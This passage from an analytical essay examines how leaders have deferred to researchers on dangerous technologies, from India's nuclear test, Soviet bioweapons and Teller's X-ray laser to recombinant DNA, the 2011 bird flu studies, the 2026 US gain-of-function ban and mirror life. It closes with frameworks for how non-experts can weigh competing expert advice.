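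Lal Bahadur Shastri, Nehru's successor, agreed to preparatory work on an underground explosion for peaceful purposes. He and Bhabha died in January 1966. Vikram Sarabhai, who succeeded Bhabha as head of the atomic programme, wanted to stop the explosives work and had the technical knowledge and official position to stop it. Yet late in 1967 Homi Sethna and Raja Ramanna, who led the main laboratory, began a larger effort than any before. Their reasons are not entirely clear. China had tested a hydrogen bomb that year, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) suggests that the time may simply have seemed right.

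Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter and by then prime minister, gave the final approval for India's first nuclear test in early 1974. She overruled two of her closest advisers, P. N. Haksar and D. P. Dhar, who doubted that India could withstand the economic and political consequences (The Wire). Their concern was reasonable, as Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, soon cut off nuclear cooperation.

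The main source for this is the autobiography of Ramanna, who led the team that designed the device. There may never be much better evidence. Abraham and Ramana cite a documentary in which Ramanna explains that the planners deliberately put no decisions on paper. Only a few senior civil servants and scientists knew of the plan. The army dug the shaft, but the defence minister, Jagjivan Ram, learned of the test only afterwards.

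*India's Nuclear Bomb* (Perkovich, 1999) draws on declassified American documents and interviews with India's scientists and military leaders, among others. Perkovich regards the 1974 approval as an aberration in a long policy of keeping the option of a bomb without building one (Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Weapons*). This is consistent with India not testing again until 1998. The scientists could not make a prime minister want a weapon, but they kept the work going for years under leaders who had not decided to have one. By 1974, Gandhi only had to approve work that was nearly finished.

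### Molecular biology and the Soviet army

In the early 1970s, by most accounts, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet military and then the party leadership under Leonid Brezhnev that the country was dangerously behind in molecular biology and that the new science could produce better weapons. Ovchinnikov was still in his thirties and ran a leading Moscow institute. The army had already been working on biological weapons since the late 1920s. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe this in their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The case fits poorly with the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's argument that Soviet weapons usually began with leaders.

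The Soviet leadership responded by creating a large second programme under civilian cover. Its best-known part was Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The programme was created around the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972, which banned such work.

Nobody could have told the leaders with confidence how feasible the weapons were, because scientists in California had only just begun joining DNA from different organisms when Ovchinnikov was making his case. Brezhnev and his colleagues also could not easily judge his motives. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's backing, had suppressed Soviet genetics for years, and the field was still recovering. A biologist who wanted laboratories, foreign equipment and hard currency had good reason to describe his subject as a source of weapons. Ovchinnikov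 may have believed in the military promise, used it to rescue his science, or both.

Accounts of how Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leadership come largely from two scientists who joined the programme after the decision. Igor Domaradskij helped to direct the research from 1973. Ken Alibek joined in 1975 and became Biopreparat's deputy director before leaving for the United States in 1992. Both knew the programme well, but what they say about its origins must be partly hearsay. Ovchinnikov died in 1988 without giving his own version, and the Russian military archives remain closed.

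There was little chance of an outside check, because the convention provided for no inspections and a scientist who doubted the weapons could not publish his doubts. The later programme did breed bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, so the promise had some basis. It is also doubtful that better understanding would have stopped the leaders, because they knew they were signing a treaty against biological weapons and expanded the work anyway.

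### The X-ray laser

Researchers were promoting something real with the hydrogen bomb, and probably with molecular biology, but not with the X-ray laser, or at least not on anything like the terms they promised. An adviser who had learned only to take enthusiastic physicists seriously would have made the wrong decision about the X-ray laser.

The idea for an X-ray laser came from Livermore, the laboratory that Teller had helped to found in 1952. A nuclear explosion gives off much of its energy as X-rays. Physicists at Livermore hoped to surround a bomb with thin rods that would turn some of those X-rays into narrow laser beams in the instant before the explosion destroyed the rods. If each rod pointed at a different missile, one bomb in space might destroy many missiles at once.

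Teller described the X-ray laser work to Reagan in September 1982, and Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller was pushing "an exciting idea". The following March, in the speech that led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Teller was only one influence on him. Reagan had disliked relying on retaliation for years, the Joint Chiefs had recently encouraged him to look at defences, and he did not mention X-ray lasers in the speech. But Teller's claims made a defence sound much closer than it was.

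William Broad of the New York Times reconstructed what followed in *Teller's War* (1992). In December 1983, days after an encouraging underground test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that the X-ray laser was "entering the engineering phase". This implied that the scientific questions were largely settled, which they were not. Keyworth was a physicist, but he had got his job partly through Teller's recommendation.

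A year later Teller went further in letters to the arms control adviser Paul Nitze and the national security adviser Robert McFarlane. He wrote that a single module of a more advanced laser, the size of "an executive desk", could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its field of view. Livermore had not shown that such a device was possible.

Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons development at Livermore and was responsible for the project, supported the research but objected to both sets of claims. He drafted a letter telling Keyworth that the laser was nowhere near the engineering phase, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it. Woodruff tried to send another correction after the letter to Nitze, but Batzel stopped that too. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and later complained that Teller and his protégé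 Lowell Wood had given the country's leaders "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements.

The test results were also weaker than they had looked. Physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, found that the beryllium mirrors in the measuring equipment could glow when X-rays hit them, which made the laser seem brighter than it was. A test in December 1985 with improved instruments gave a much dimmer beam. A more basic problem was that X-rays do not travel far through air, so the Soviet Union could protect its missiles by giving them faster engines that burned out before the missiles left the atmosphere.

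In April 1987, more than three years after Teller's letter about engineering, the American Physical Society's study group of outside scientists reported on the main kinds of beam weapon then under consideration. The group, which had access to classified material, said that many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser still needed validation before anyone could evaluate its use in missile defence. It also said that, even in the best circumstances, it would take ten or more years of intensive research to reach an informed decision on whether beam weapons in general could work and survive an attack.

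It is hard to say how Reagan's officials should have known whether to believe Teller. His reputation was a poor guide. He had been much too optimistic about the hydrogen bomb in 1944, but the country eventually built one, partly thanks to him, and anyone who remembered 1949 might have thought that the doubters had been wrong before. Woodruff, the head of the programme, had written corrections within weeks of Teller's letters, so Keyworth or Nitze could probably have had a more accurate account by asking Livermore whether Woodruff agreed with Teller.

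Better information would probably not have ended the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan wanted for his own reasons, but it might have saved some of the money spent on the X-ray laser. By the late 1980s Teller and Wood were promoting a different defence, a swarm of small non-nuclear interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. The X-ray laser project ended in 1992 without producing a weapon.

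## Have reviewers in biology caught dangerous research any earlier?

Outside physicists reported on the X-ray laser more than three years after Teller first oversold it to the White House. Biologists have sometimes acted earlier. In 1974 they paused some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed, and in 2024 they warned about an organism that nobody yet knew how to make. But in 2011 American officials closely reviewed two dangerous influenza experiments only when the papers were ready to print.

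### Recombinant DNA, 1973–77

By 1973 scientists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which then copied it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried about what would happen if a strain carrying tumour-virus genes or new drug resistance escaped from the lab.

The scientists doing recombinant DNA research were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, postponed one of his own experiments in 1971 after a colleague at another laboratory telephoned to object. In April 1974, at the request of the president of the National Academy of Sciences, he gathered a small group of scientists at MIT. That July they published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked everyone to hold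 off on experiments with animal tumour viruses and on those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in science, and reports that everyone observed it, although many scientists protested. Physicists had tried something similar in 1939, when Szilard asked colleagues not to publish on chain reactions, but a French group published anyway.

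The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended (134 according to Time), along with some lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976.

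NIH could enforce the guidelines only through its grants. The guidelines are still "a term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026) and apply to institutions that NIH supports. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have covered industry too, but passed none.

Critics have long complained that the scientists at Asilomar chose a question they could answer. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological warfare and the alteration of human genes, which left laboratory safety. Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote histories of the controversy, argued in somewhat different ways that molecular biologists kept control of the decision by treating the problem as one of accidents. That description seems fair, since the participants did not discuss the most dangerous use of their science, which the Soviet army was already pursuing in secret.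 But a meeting that had also taken on weapons and human heredity might have ended without any rules.

### The Cambridge hearings

For a few months in 1976, city councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took part of the decision about recombinant DNA research away from the scientists. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the work, and a local weekly had run an exposé. The council held hearings on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand scientists' abbreviations (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976)). The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an activist account.

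The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research as well as neutral citizens, but the city manager rejected that because he expected antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead appointed seven residents. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development (Krimsky), and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They ran the inquiry like a jury. *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours.

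The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council made nearly all of its recommendations law, and Vellucci voted in favour. Institutions had to write a manual of their procedures (Cambridge City Council, 1977), train their workers in safety and put representatives of the laboratory technicians on their biohazard committees.

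These were modest additions, but the technicians would have been the first to catch any infection, and they had no seat under the scientists' own rules. The council also had a power that NIH lacked, because a city ordinance applies to anyone working in the city, whoever funds the research. The board's main limitation was that it started late, when researchers had already been splicing genes for three years. It also depended on expert witnesses to understand the risks. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, but also that the existing data supported them.

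### The bird flu experiments of 2011

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passes between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in influenza research. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. NIH paid for both studies.

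NIH could have asked about the danger before it funded the ferret studies. In 2004 a National Academies committee under the biologist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed in advance. Paul Keim, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, said that the ferret studies fitted at least two, because they changed which animals a pathogen could infect and made it more transmissible. An expert panel had considered such work earlier but concentrated on keeping the virus inside the laboratory. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that concerns about dual use, the possibility that someone might use the results to do harm, "didn't really surface".

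They surfaced in September 2011, when Fouchier presented his results at a scientific meeting. By then the virus existed and the papers were on their way to Science and Nature. In December Keim's board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended publishing them without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its advice was nonbinding, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes, but NIH agreed with it and both journals waited. The researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

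The board reversed itself three months later. A World Health Organization panel, made up mostly of influenza researchers, had declined in February to support redaction. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had sponsored both projects, said the panel had seen new data and asked the board to reconsider (MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*). At the end of March, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012)). Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. He may have been wrong about their motives, but the funder had a stake in the outcome. The board could do little by then anyway, because the virus already existed and many scientists knew roughly how Fouchier had made it.

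### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

The American government has been trying to review research earlier ever since. The day before the NSABB announced its votes, officials launched a policy for reviewing federally funded dual-use research, and in 2014 they gave universities duties too. That October, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding new gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such studies change a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or contagious. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for its own reviewers to examine the riskiest proposals before it funded them. The framework's weakness was that the funding agency decided which proposals to refer, and it referred only a handful.

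Officials still often learned of alarming research through publicity. In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two coronavirus strains, and federal officials started asking questions after newspapers reported on a preprint. The university said it had not needed NIH's permission because it had used its own money. Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that every few years someone publishes an alarming experiment and the government works out what to do about it afterwards.

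In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a new policy within months. The government had little authority over private research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explained that month that no overarching federal law governed laboratory biosafety, and that the main exception covered only listed pathogens and toxins. The deadlines passed without a policy, and in September Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

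The policy came out on 20 July 2026, as the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for work that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. For work that might lead to one of them, the review goes roughly like this:

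1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist decides whether the project could qualify and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it could, a committee at the university helps to weigh the risks and benefits and to plan changes that would keep the work clear of the ban.
3. A single national board, separate from the funding agencies, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency decides. If it pays, the university committee checks the project at least once a year.

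Under these rules NIH could not have funded the ferret experiments, since both teams set out to produce a banned result. That is a real improvement on 2011, but the process still starts with the scientist's own judgement. The national board may audit up to a quarter of the answers that say a project is harmless, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years if an answer is false. Universities that receive federal money must report risky work they fund from other sources, but only once a year. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow it. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

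Many scientists think the wording is too vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict what it will produce. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said he would rather see money go into safe facilities and training (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

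The early results give the critics some support. The 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them involve tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few people expect it to start a sudden pandemic. Other paused projects studied antibodies and did not use the pathogen. Agencies had until about 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* (2026), a list of NIH notices with entries up to the 16th, includes no notice for this policy and still shows the flagged research as paused.

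### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life mostly uses just one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, partly because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

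In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by molecules that fit their receptors, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would mostly not fit. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it. It might still find food, because some nutrients have no handedness. It could therefore perhaps spread through soil, water, animals and people with little to stop it. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria even as an experiment, however good the containment, and that funders should refuse to pay for such work.

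Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had received public money from the National Science Foundation for early steps. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published with the warning, explains that such researchers had assumed a mirror organism would hardly interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless. The foundation's grant reviewers presumably assumed the same. Here too, the usual review before funding had missed the danger, and researchers found it by re-examining their own project.

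Nobody can test the warning about mirror life without making the organism, so the objections are mostly about what to do. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* reports a poll of professionals in which 27% supported prohibiting research aimed at mirror organisms, 31% opposed it and 42% were unsure. More than a third did not know how risky mirror life would be, though nobody called it riskless. Still, 80% thought governments should already be considering rules.

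It is also hard to know where a ban should start. The United Nations University, summarising a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Some work falls between the two and might serve either purpose. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs cheaply but would also be a large part of a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins among the possible precursors.

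Funders and governments have acted fairly quickly on mirror life, given that it does not exist. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse (The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders as a step towards regulation. The American ban of July 2026, which came 19 months after the warning, covers the "creation of mirror organisms", again in a footnote. It stops only federal money, and might well not cover work on a mirror ribosome. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026.

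According to the December 2024 essay, mirror bacteria were decades away unless AI or another technology sped up biology. Such a speedup looks more likely now than it did then.

### Why some reviews came early

The earliest warnings came from researchers who could see the danger before any official could and who had fairly little to lose by stopping. Berg's colleagues paused a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and the mirror-life scientists gave up an organism they expected to be years away. By contrast, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments and believed the results would help protect people from a pandemic. A system that relies on researchers to raise the alarm will miss cases like theirs, where the people who know most about the work disagree that it is dangerous.

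Public funding gives outsiders a chance to refuse an experiment before it begins, because scientists have to describe it to get a grant, but reviewers may not ask the right question. NIH had that chance with H5N1, and the National Science Foundation had it with mirror cells. When the money is private, there may be no application to review. Congress left that gap open in 1977 and has mostly left it open since. Much the same gap exists for frontier labs, which pay for their own research.

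Both fields were also small, which helped. In 1974 Berg could reach nearly all the relevant researchers with a letter published in two journals, and a scientist who ignored it would have had to face colleagues at the next conference. This peer pressure weakens as techniques become cheaper and more people learn them, and it did not restrain the secret Soviet programme.

Reviewing research early also means judging it on less evidence. The feared accidents with recombinant DNA did not happen, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within about three years. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The risks of the tuberculosis studies whose grants have been on hold since 2025 may also have been overestimated, but the researchers will not find out until NIH issues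 its new rules.

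## Why do leaders defer, and can a non-expert do better?

All the leaders in these cases knew far less than the researchers, but they handled their ignorance differently. Churchill approved the bomb on one adviser's summary. Six weeks later, Roosevelt funded research into whether a bomb was feasible and kept the decision to produce it for himself. A good explanation of deference has to account for this difference as well as the leaders' shared ignorance.

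### Researchers who know more than their paymasters

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as a government, pays an agent, such as a laboratory, for work that the agent understands better. The government cannot easily judge whether an attractive proposal is sound before paying for it. Once the work is done, it also struggles to distinguish bad luck from poor work or overly optimistic reporting, and a laboratory that wants more money has little reason to help it do so.

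The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that whole fields may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they compete for funds. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying, because companies may have chosen better drugs to study or left bad results unpublished.

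The X-ray laser fits the theory best. Teller oversold it, Livermore's director held back the corrections, and physicists at the rival laboratory, Los Alamos, found the fault in the measurements. Standard remedies include paying two rival agents who have reason to expose each other's errors, outside audits, and payment in stages.

The self-interest theory fits Britain in 1941 less well. Frisch and Peierls volunteered that Britain might not want to use their weapon, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were mainly seeking money. Cherwell gave the project worse odds than its own scientists did. The MAUD Committee badly underestimated the cost of the plant, but the more cautious American reviewers did too, so the cause was probably inexperience. A government that looks only for self-interest will miss mistakes caused by inexperience.

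Principal–agent theory also assumes that the principal knows what he wants. Reagan could at least have said what a successful missile defence would do. Churchill could have specified a bomb's power in a contract, but not the relations between states that he hoped would follow from it.

### Snow's case against the single adviser

C. P. Snow, a novelist and civil servant who had trained as a scientist, described the long quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann in his 1960 Harvard lectures, published as *Science and Government*. According to The Spectator's 1961 review, *Salesmen in Power*, Tizard fought from 1935 to make radar the backbone of British air defence. Lindemann promoted gadgets such as air-to-air bombing, and his colleagues overruled him. But he was Churchill's friend and came to power with him in 1940.

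Snow's main example of the harm came in 1942, when Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, estimated how many German houses British bombers could destroy. Tizard thought the estimate was five times too high and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it was six times too high, but the government followed Cherwell. Snow wrote that the post-war bombing survey found the estimate ten times too high. He called Cherwell's influence "court politics", meaning he exercised it through one powerful man, and wanted no scientist to hold such a position again.

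A critic in The Spectator (1962) objected that nobody can stop a prime minister from having a confidant. If he appointed a personal military adviser, the head of the army could only press the general staff's collective advice harder. The critic still saw a strong case for a scientific general staff that would make joint recommendations. Snow's confidence in scientists as a group also had opponents. Robert Hutchins, who had run the University of Chicago while it housed one of the bomb project's laboratories, called scientists "the worst kind of academic politicians" in *Science, Scientists and Politics* (1987).

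Snow's argument describes Churchill well, but Roosevelt relied almost as heavily on one man, Bush. The difference is that Bush sent the uranium work out for review three times and was dissatisfied with the first two reports. A committee doesn't guarantee good results either, since the Briggs committee had several members and still lost more than a year. Having someone examine the advice before the leader acts on it seems to matter more than the number of advisers.

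### Zuckerman, Evangelista and the laboratories

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who became chief scientific adviser to the British government, thought new weapons started with laboratory staff rather than with any military need. A background paper from Pugwash (2000), an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, quotes him as writing that on nuclear weapons the military chiefs of both sides "usually serve only as a channel" for "the men in the laboratories". In *Britain and the bomb*, Zuckerman (1981) repeated a remark from twenty years earlier, that no military genius or experience went into designing the intercontinental missile. He thought the firms that made the missiles could operate them just as well if someone wrote the name of a city on each one. He concluded that politicians would "have to take charge of the technical men".

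According to the archive summary of GBH's *Interview with Solly Zuckerman, 1987* (1987), Zuckerman argued that scientists drive the arms race because generals and politicians would have nothing to go on without their work. But this shows only that scientists' work is necessary for the arms race. Leaders turn down many technical ideas, and Zuckerman's argument does not explain why they accept the ones they do.

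Matthew Evangelista, the political scientist, has a better answer. Evangelista, in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, a 1988 book based on Soviet and American sources, finds that American weapons ideas rise from corporate or government researchers and military officials, whereas Soviet ones came from the top in response to foreign developments. He divides the American process into five stages, which the hydrogen bomb illustrates:

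1. *Technocratic initiative.* Researchers see a technical possibility, as Teller did during the war.
2. *Consensus-building.* They find allies among colleagues, officers and officials. Lawrence, Alvarez and Strauss were all on Teller's side by October 1949.
3. *Promotion.* The allies present the idea to Congress and senior officials as the answer to a threat.
4. *Open window.* An outside event makes politicians receptive. The Soviet test of August 1949 did this.
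5. *High-level endorsement.* The president approves, as Truman did in January 1950.

The order of events was less neat in this case, because most of the lobbying came after the Soviet test had already created the opportunity. Evangelista's main example, battlefield nuclear weapons, supports Zuckerman more directly. In *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, Evangelista (1989) describes the syllabus of a 1947–48 American army staff college course on atomic warfare, which gave no sign of plans to support ground troops with nuclear weapons. He also traces missile defence to pressure from below, mainly from Livermore. By March 1982, a year before Reagan's speech, a stockbroker was telling investors that funding for missile defence had risen 57% in a year and would double in the next.

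A proposal that has come this far reaches the leader with the support of many officials, officers and congressmen. He may think they reached their views independently, when most of them heard about the idea from the same few researchers. But Churchill's approval in 1941 fits the stages poorly. The war had opened the policy window long before, and his circle was so small that nobody needed to build much of a coalition.

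### Fear and secrecy

A leader who cannot follow the physics can still understand that an enemy might build the weapon first. Cherwell used that argument in his minute to Churchill, and it seems to have been decisive for Truman in 1950.

Fear of a rival does not explain the timing in other cases. Roosevelt heard about the German danger in October 1939, but his government did little for two years. Shastri authorised only preparatory work after China's 1964 nuclear test, and India took nearly ten years to test a device. Leaders who fear a rival seem to approve a project quickly only when they also believe the technology will work, and they usually learn that from researchers. The fear may come from researchers too. The refugee physicists had good reason to worry about Germany, but neither Roosevelt nor Churchill could easily check how far the Germans had got.

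Secrecy does more to explain why bad advice survives than why leaders take it. Snow wrote about "closed politics", in which nobody can appeal to a larger assembly, and about the "euphoria of secrecy" among insiders. In January 1950 Oppenheimer's committee was not allowed to see the Joint Chiefs' critique, so it could not respond. But even when work is open to criticism, critics may still overlook important questions. The bird flu experiments of 2011 had ordinary public funding, and a panel of experts had discussed such work beforehand without paying much attention to misuse.

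The difference between Roosevelt and Churchill in 1941 probably had more to do with Bush's willingness to seek outside reviews than with fear or secrecy. Both leaders faced the same enemy and insisted on secrecy, so those factors don't account for the difference. Roosevelt could also accept the delay more easily, because his country was not yet at war.

### How a layman can judge between experts

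The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layman who relies on an expert must do so blindly, since he lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. A layman can have reasons for believing that an expert has good reasons, and if two experts disagree he may be able to tell which one is more credible. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

1. *The experts' arguments.* The layman cannot check the technical premises, but he can notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answer to his own. Fluency is a poor guide, because people can practise it.
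2. *Agreement from other experts.*
3. *Appraisals of the experts by others*, including degrees and professional posts.
4. *Interests and biases.*
5. *Track records.* Goldman thinks these may be the best evidence. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see whether the astronomer was right.

Agreement is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The weight of that evidence is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the layman should multiply that weight by

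P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y would agree with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and Y's support adds no evidence that X is right. A hundred followers like Y add none either. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 20% when X is wrong, the ratio is 4, and his support is evidence for X's claim. This can be true even if Y learned everything from X, provided he looked for mistakes before he agreed.

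In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about followers is not generally true and that Goldman's formal proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle also needs care in practice, because a follower may have chosen his leader for good reasons, and then his loyalty is some evidence about the leader. But the loyalty of congressmen who had met only Teller would not help a president much.

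### Cherwell's advice in August 1941

Churchill had two estimates: the scientists' odds of ten to one in favour, or about 91%, and Cherwell's range of 33% to 50%. He did not have to decide who was right, because both the scientists and Cherwell wanted to go ahead. Nobody made the case against it to him, so he could not watch the two sides answer each other. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who sat through 75 hours of testimony on recombinant DNA had much more opportunity to do that.

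Cherwell's agreement with the committee was useful evidence, but weaker than it looked, because he or his representative had attended the technical meetings and he had learned much of what he knew from the people he was assessing. He did give lower odds than the committee, which suggests that he had thought critically about what he learned. Lord Hankey's panel was more independent, but it reported a month too late to inform the decision.

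Cherwell was an Oxford professor of physics and ran the university's Clarendon Laboratory, but other physicists thought less of him than those credentials suggest. The Spectator's reviewer called him "clever but shallow". He also had a stake in the project, because the Clarendon was working on isotope separation under a government contract. The contract was worth only £1,000 at first and £2,000 later, so it probably did not influence him much.

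Cherwell's track record was mixed, and a layman could have looked up much of it. By the summer of 1941 the Battle of Britain had shown that Tizard was right about radar. But in June 1940 Tizard had doubted that German bombers were navigating by radio beams, and Cherwell had backed the young physicist who correctly said they were. In August 1941, nine days before Cherwell's minute on the bomb, a study he had ordered showed that only about one in three British crews who claimed to have attacked their target had got within five miles of it. Churchill had reason to think Cherwell was sometimes very good at spotting official self-deception.

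A careful non-expert would probably have placed moderate trust in Cherwell's judgement of whether a bomb was feasible, and waited for a second opinion from Hankey's panel on the timetable. Tizard had a better record than Cherwell on air defence but had been much more wrong about the bomb.

Goldman's tests also help little in judging a technology's consequences, because there may be no experts on them to choose between. Galison and Bernstein list the questions at stake in the hydrogen bomb dispute, including whether anyone could build the bomb, whether it was a moral weapon, and whether the country could refuse to build it given what Americans thought of Stalin. A physicist's track record is a reason to trust their answer only to the first question.

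A layman can sometimes get the right answer by asking a simple question. In 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson was considering a defence against ballistic missiles, he asked whether it would work, and the people best qualified to judge said no, according to The New York Review of Books. Political pressure still led his administration to announce a limited system that September.

### What odds of 100,000 to one justify

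Tizard gave his odds against a bomb in 1939, when officials were wondering whether to secure the uranium in the Belgian Congo. They sound like a reason to do nothing. But a precaution is worth buying if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that it will avoid a loss, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a German bomb would have cost Britain £10 billion, roughly two years of its national income at the time. At 100,000 to one, p × L is £10 billion divided by 100,000, so the government could justify spending up to £100,000.

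Even a minister who fully believed Tizard should have paid for the early experiments. The government's first contracts with four universities eventually came to about £12,000, and it ordered another £5,000 worth of a uranium compound. On Tizard's odds, the expected benefit was several times that total. The minister should not have bought the £5 million separation plant, which was worth buying only if the chance of success was at least 1 in 2,000.

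By August 1941 the most pessimistic figure in Cherwell's minute was about one in three. If the minister uses that for p, he can justify spending £3.3 billion, and the disagreement between Cherwell and the committee makes no difference. The method appeals to a layman because he may not need to know which expert is right.

But Cherwell's one in three was only the probability that the bomb would work. Building it would save Britain only if Germany was also on the way to a bomb and a British one would prevent the damage. Suppose the chances of those were one in ten and one in two. Multiplying all three gives one in 60, which justifies spending about £167 million. That easily covers the plant the MAUD Committee described, but not the American plant as built, which cost at least $870 million, or more than £200 million. Two of the three probabilities are about intelligence and politics, so a prime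 minister had no reason to leave them to a physicist.

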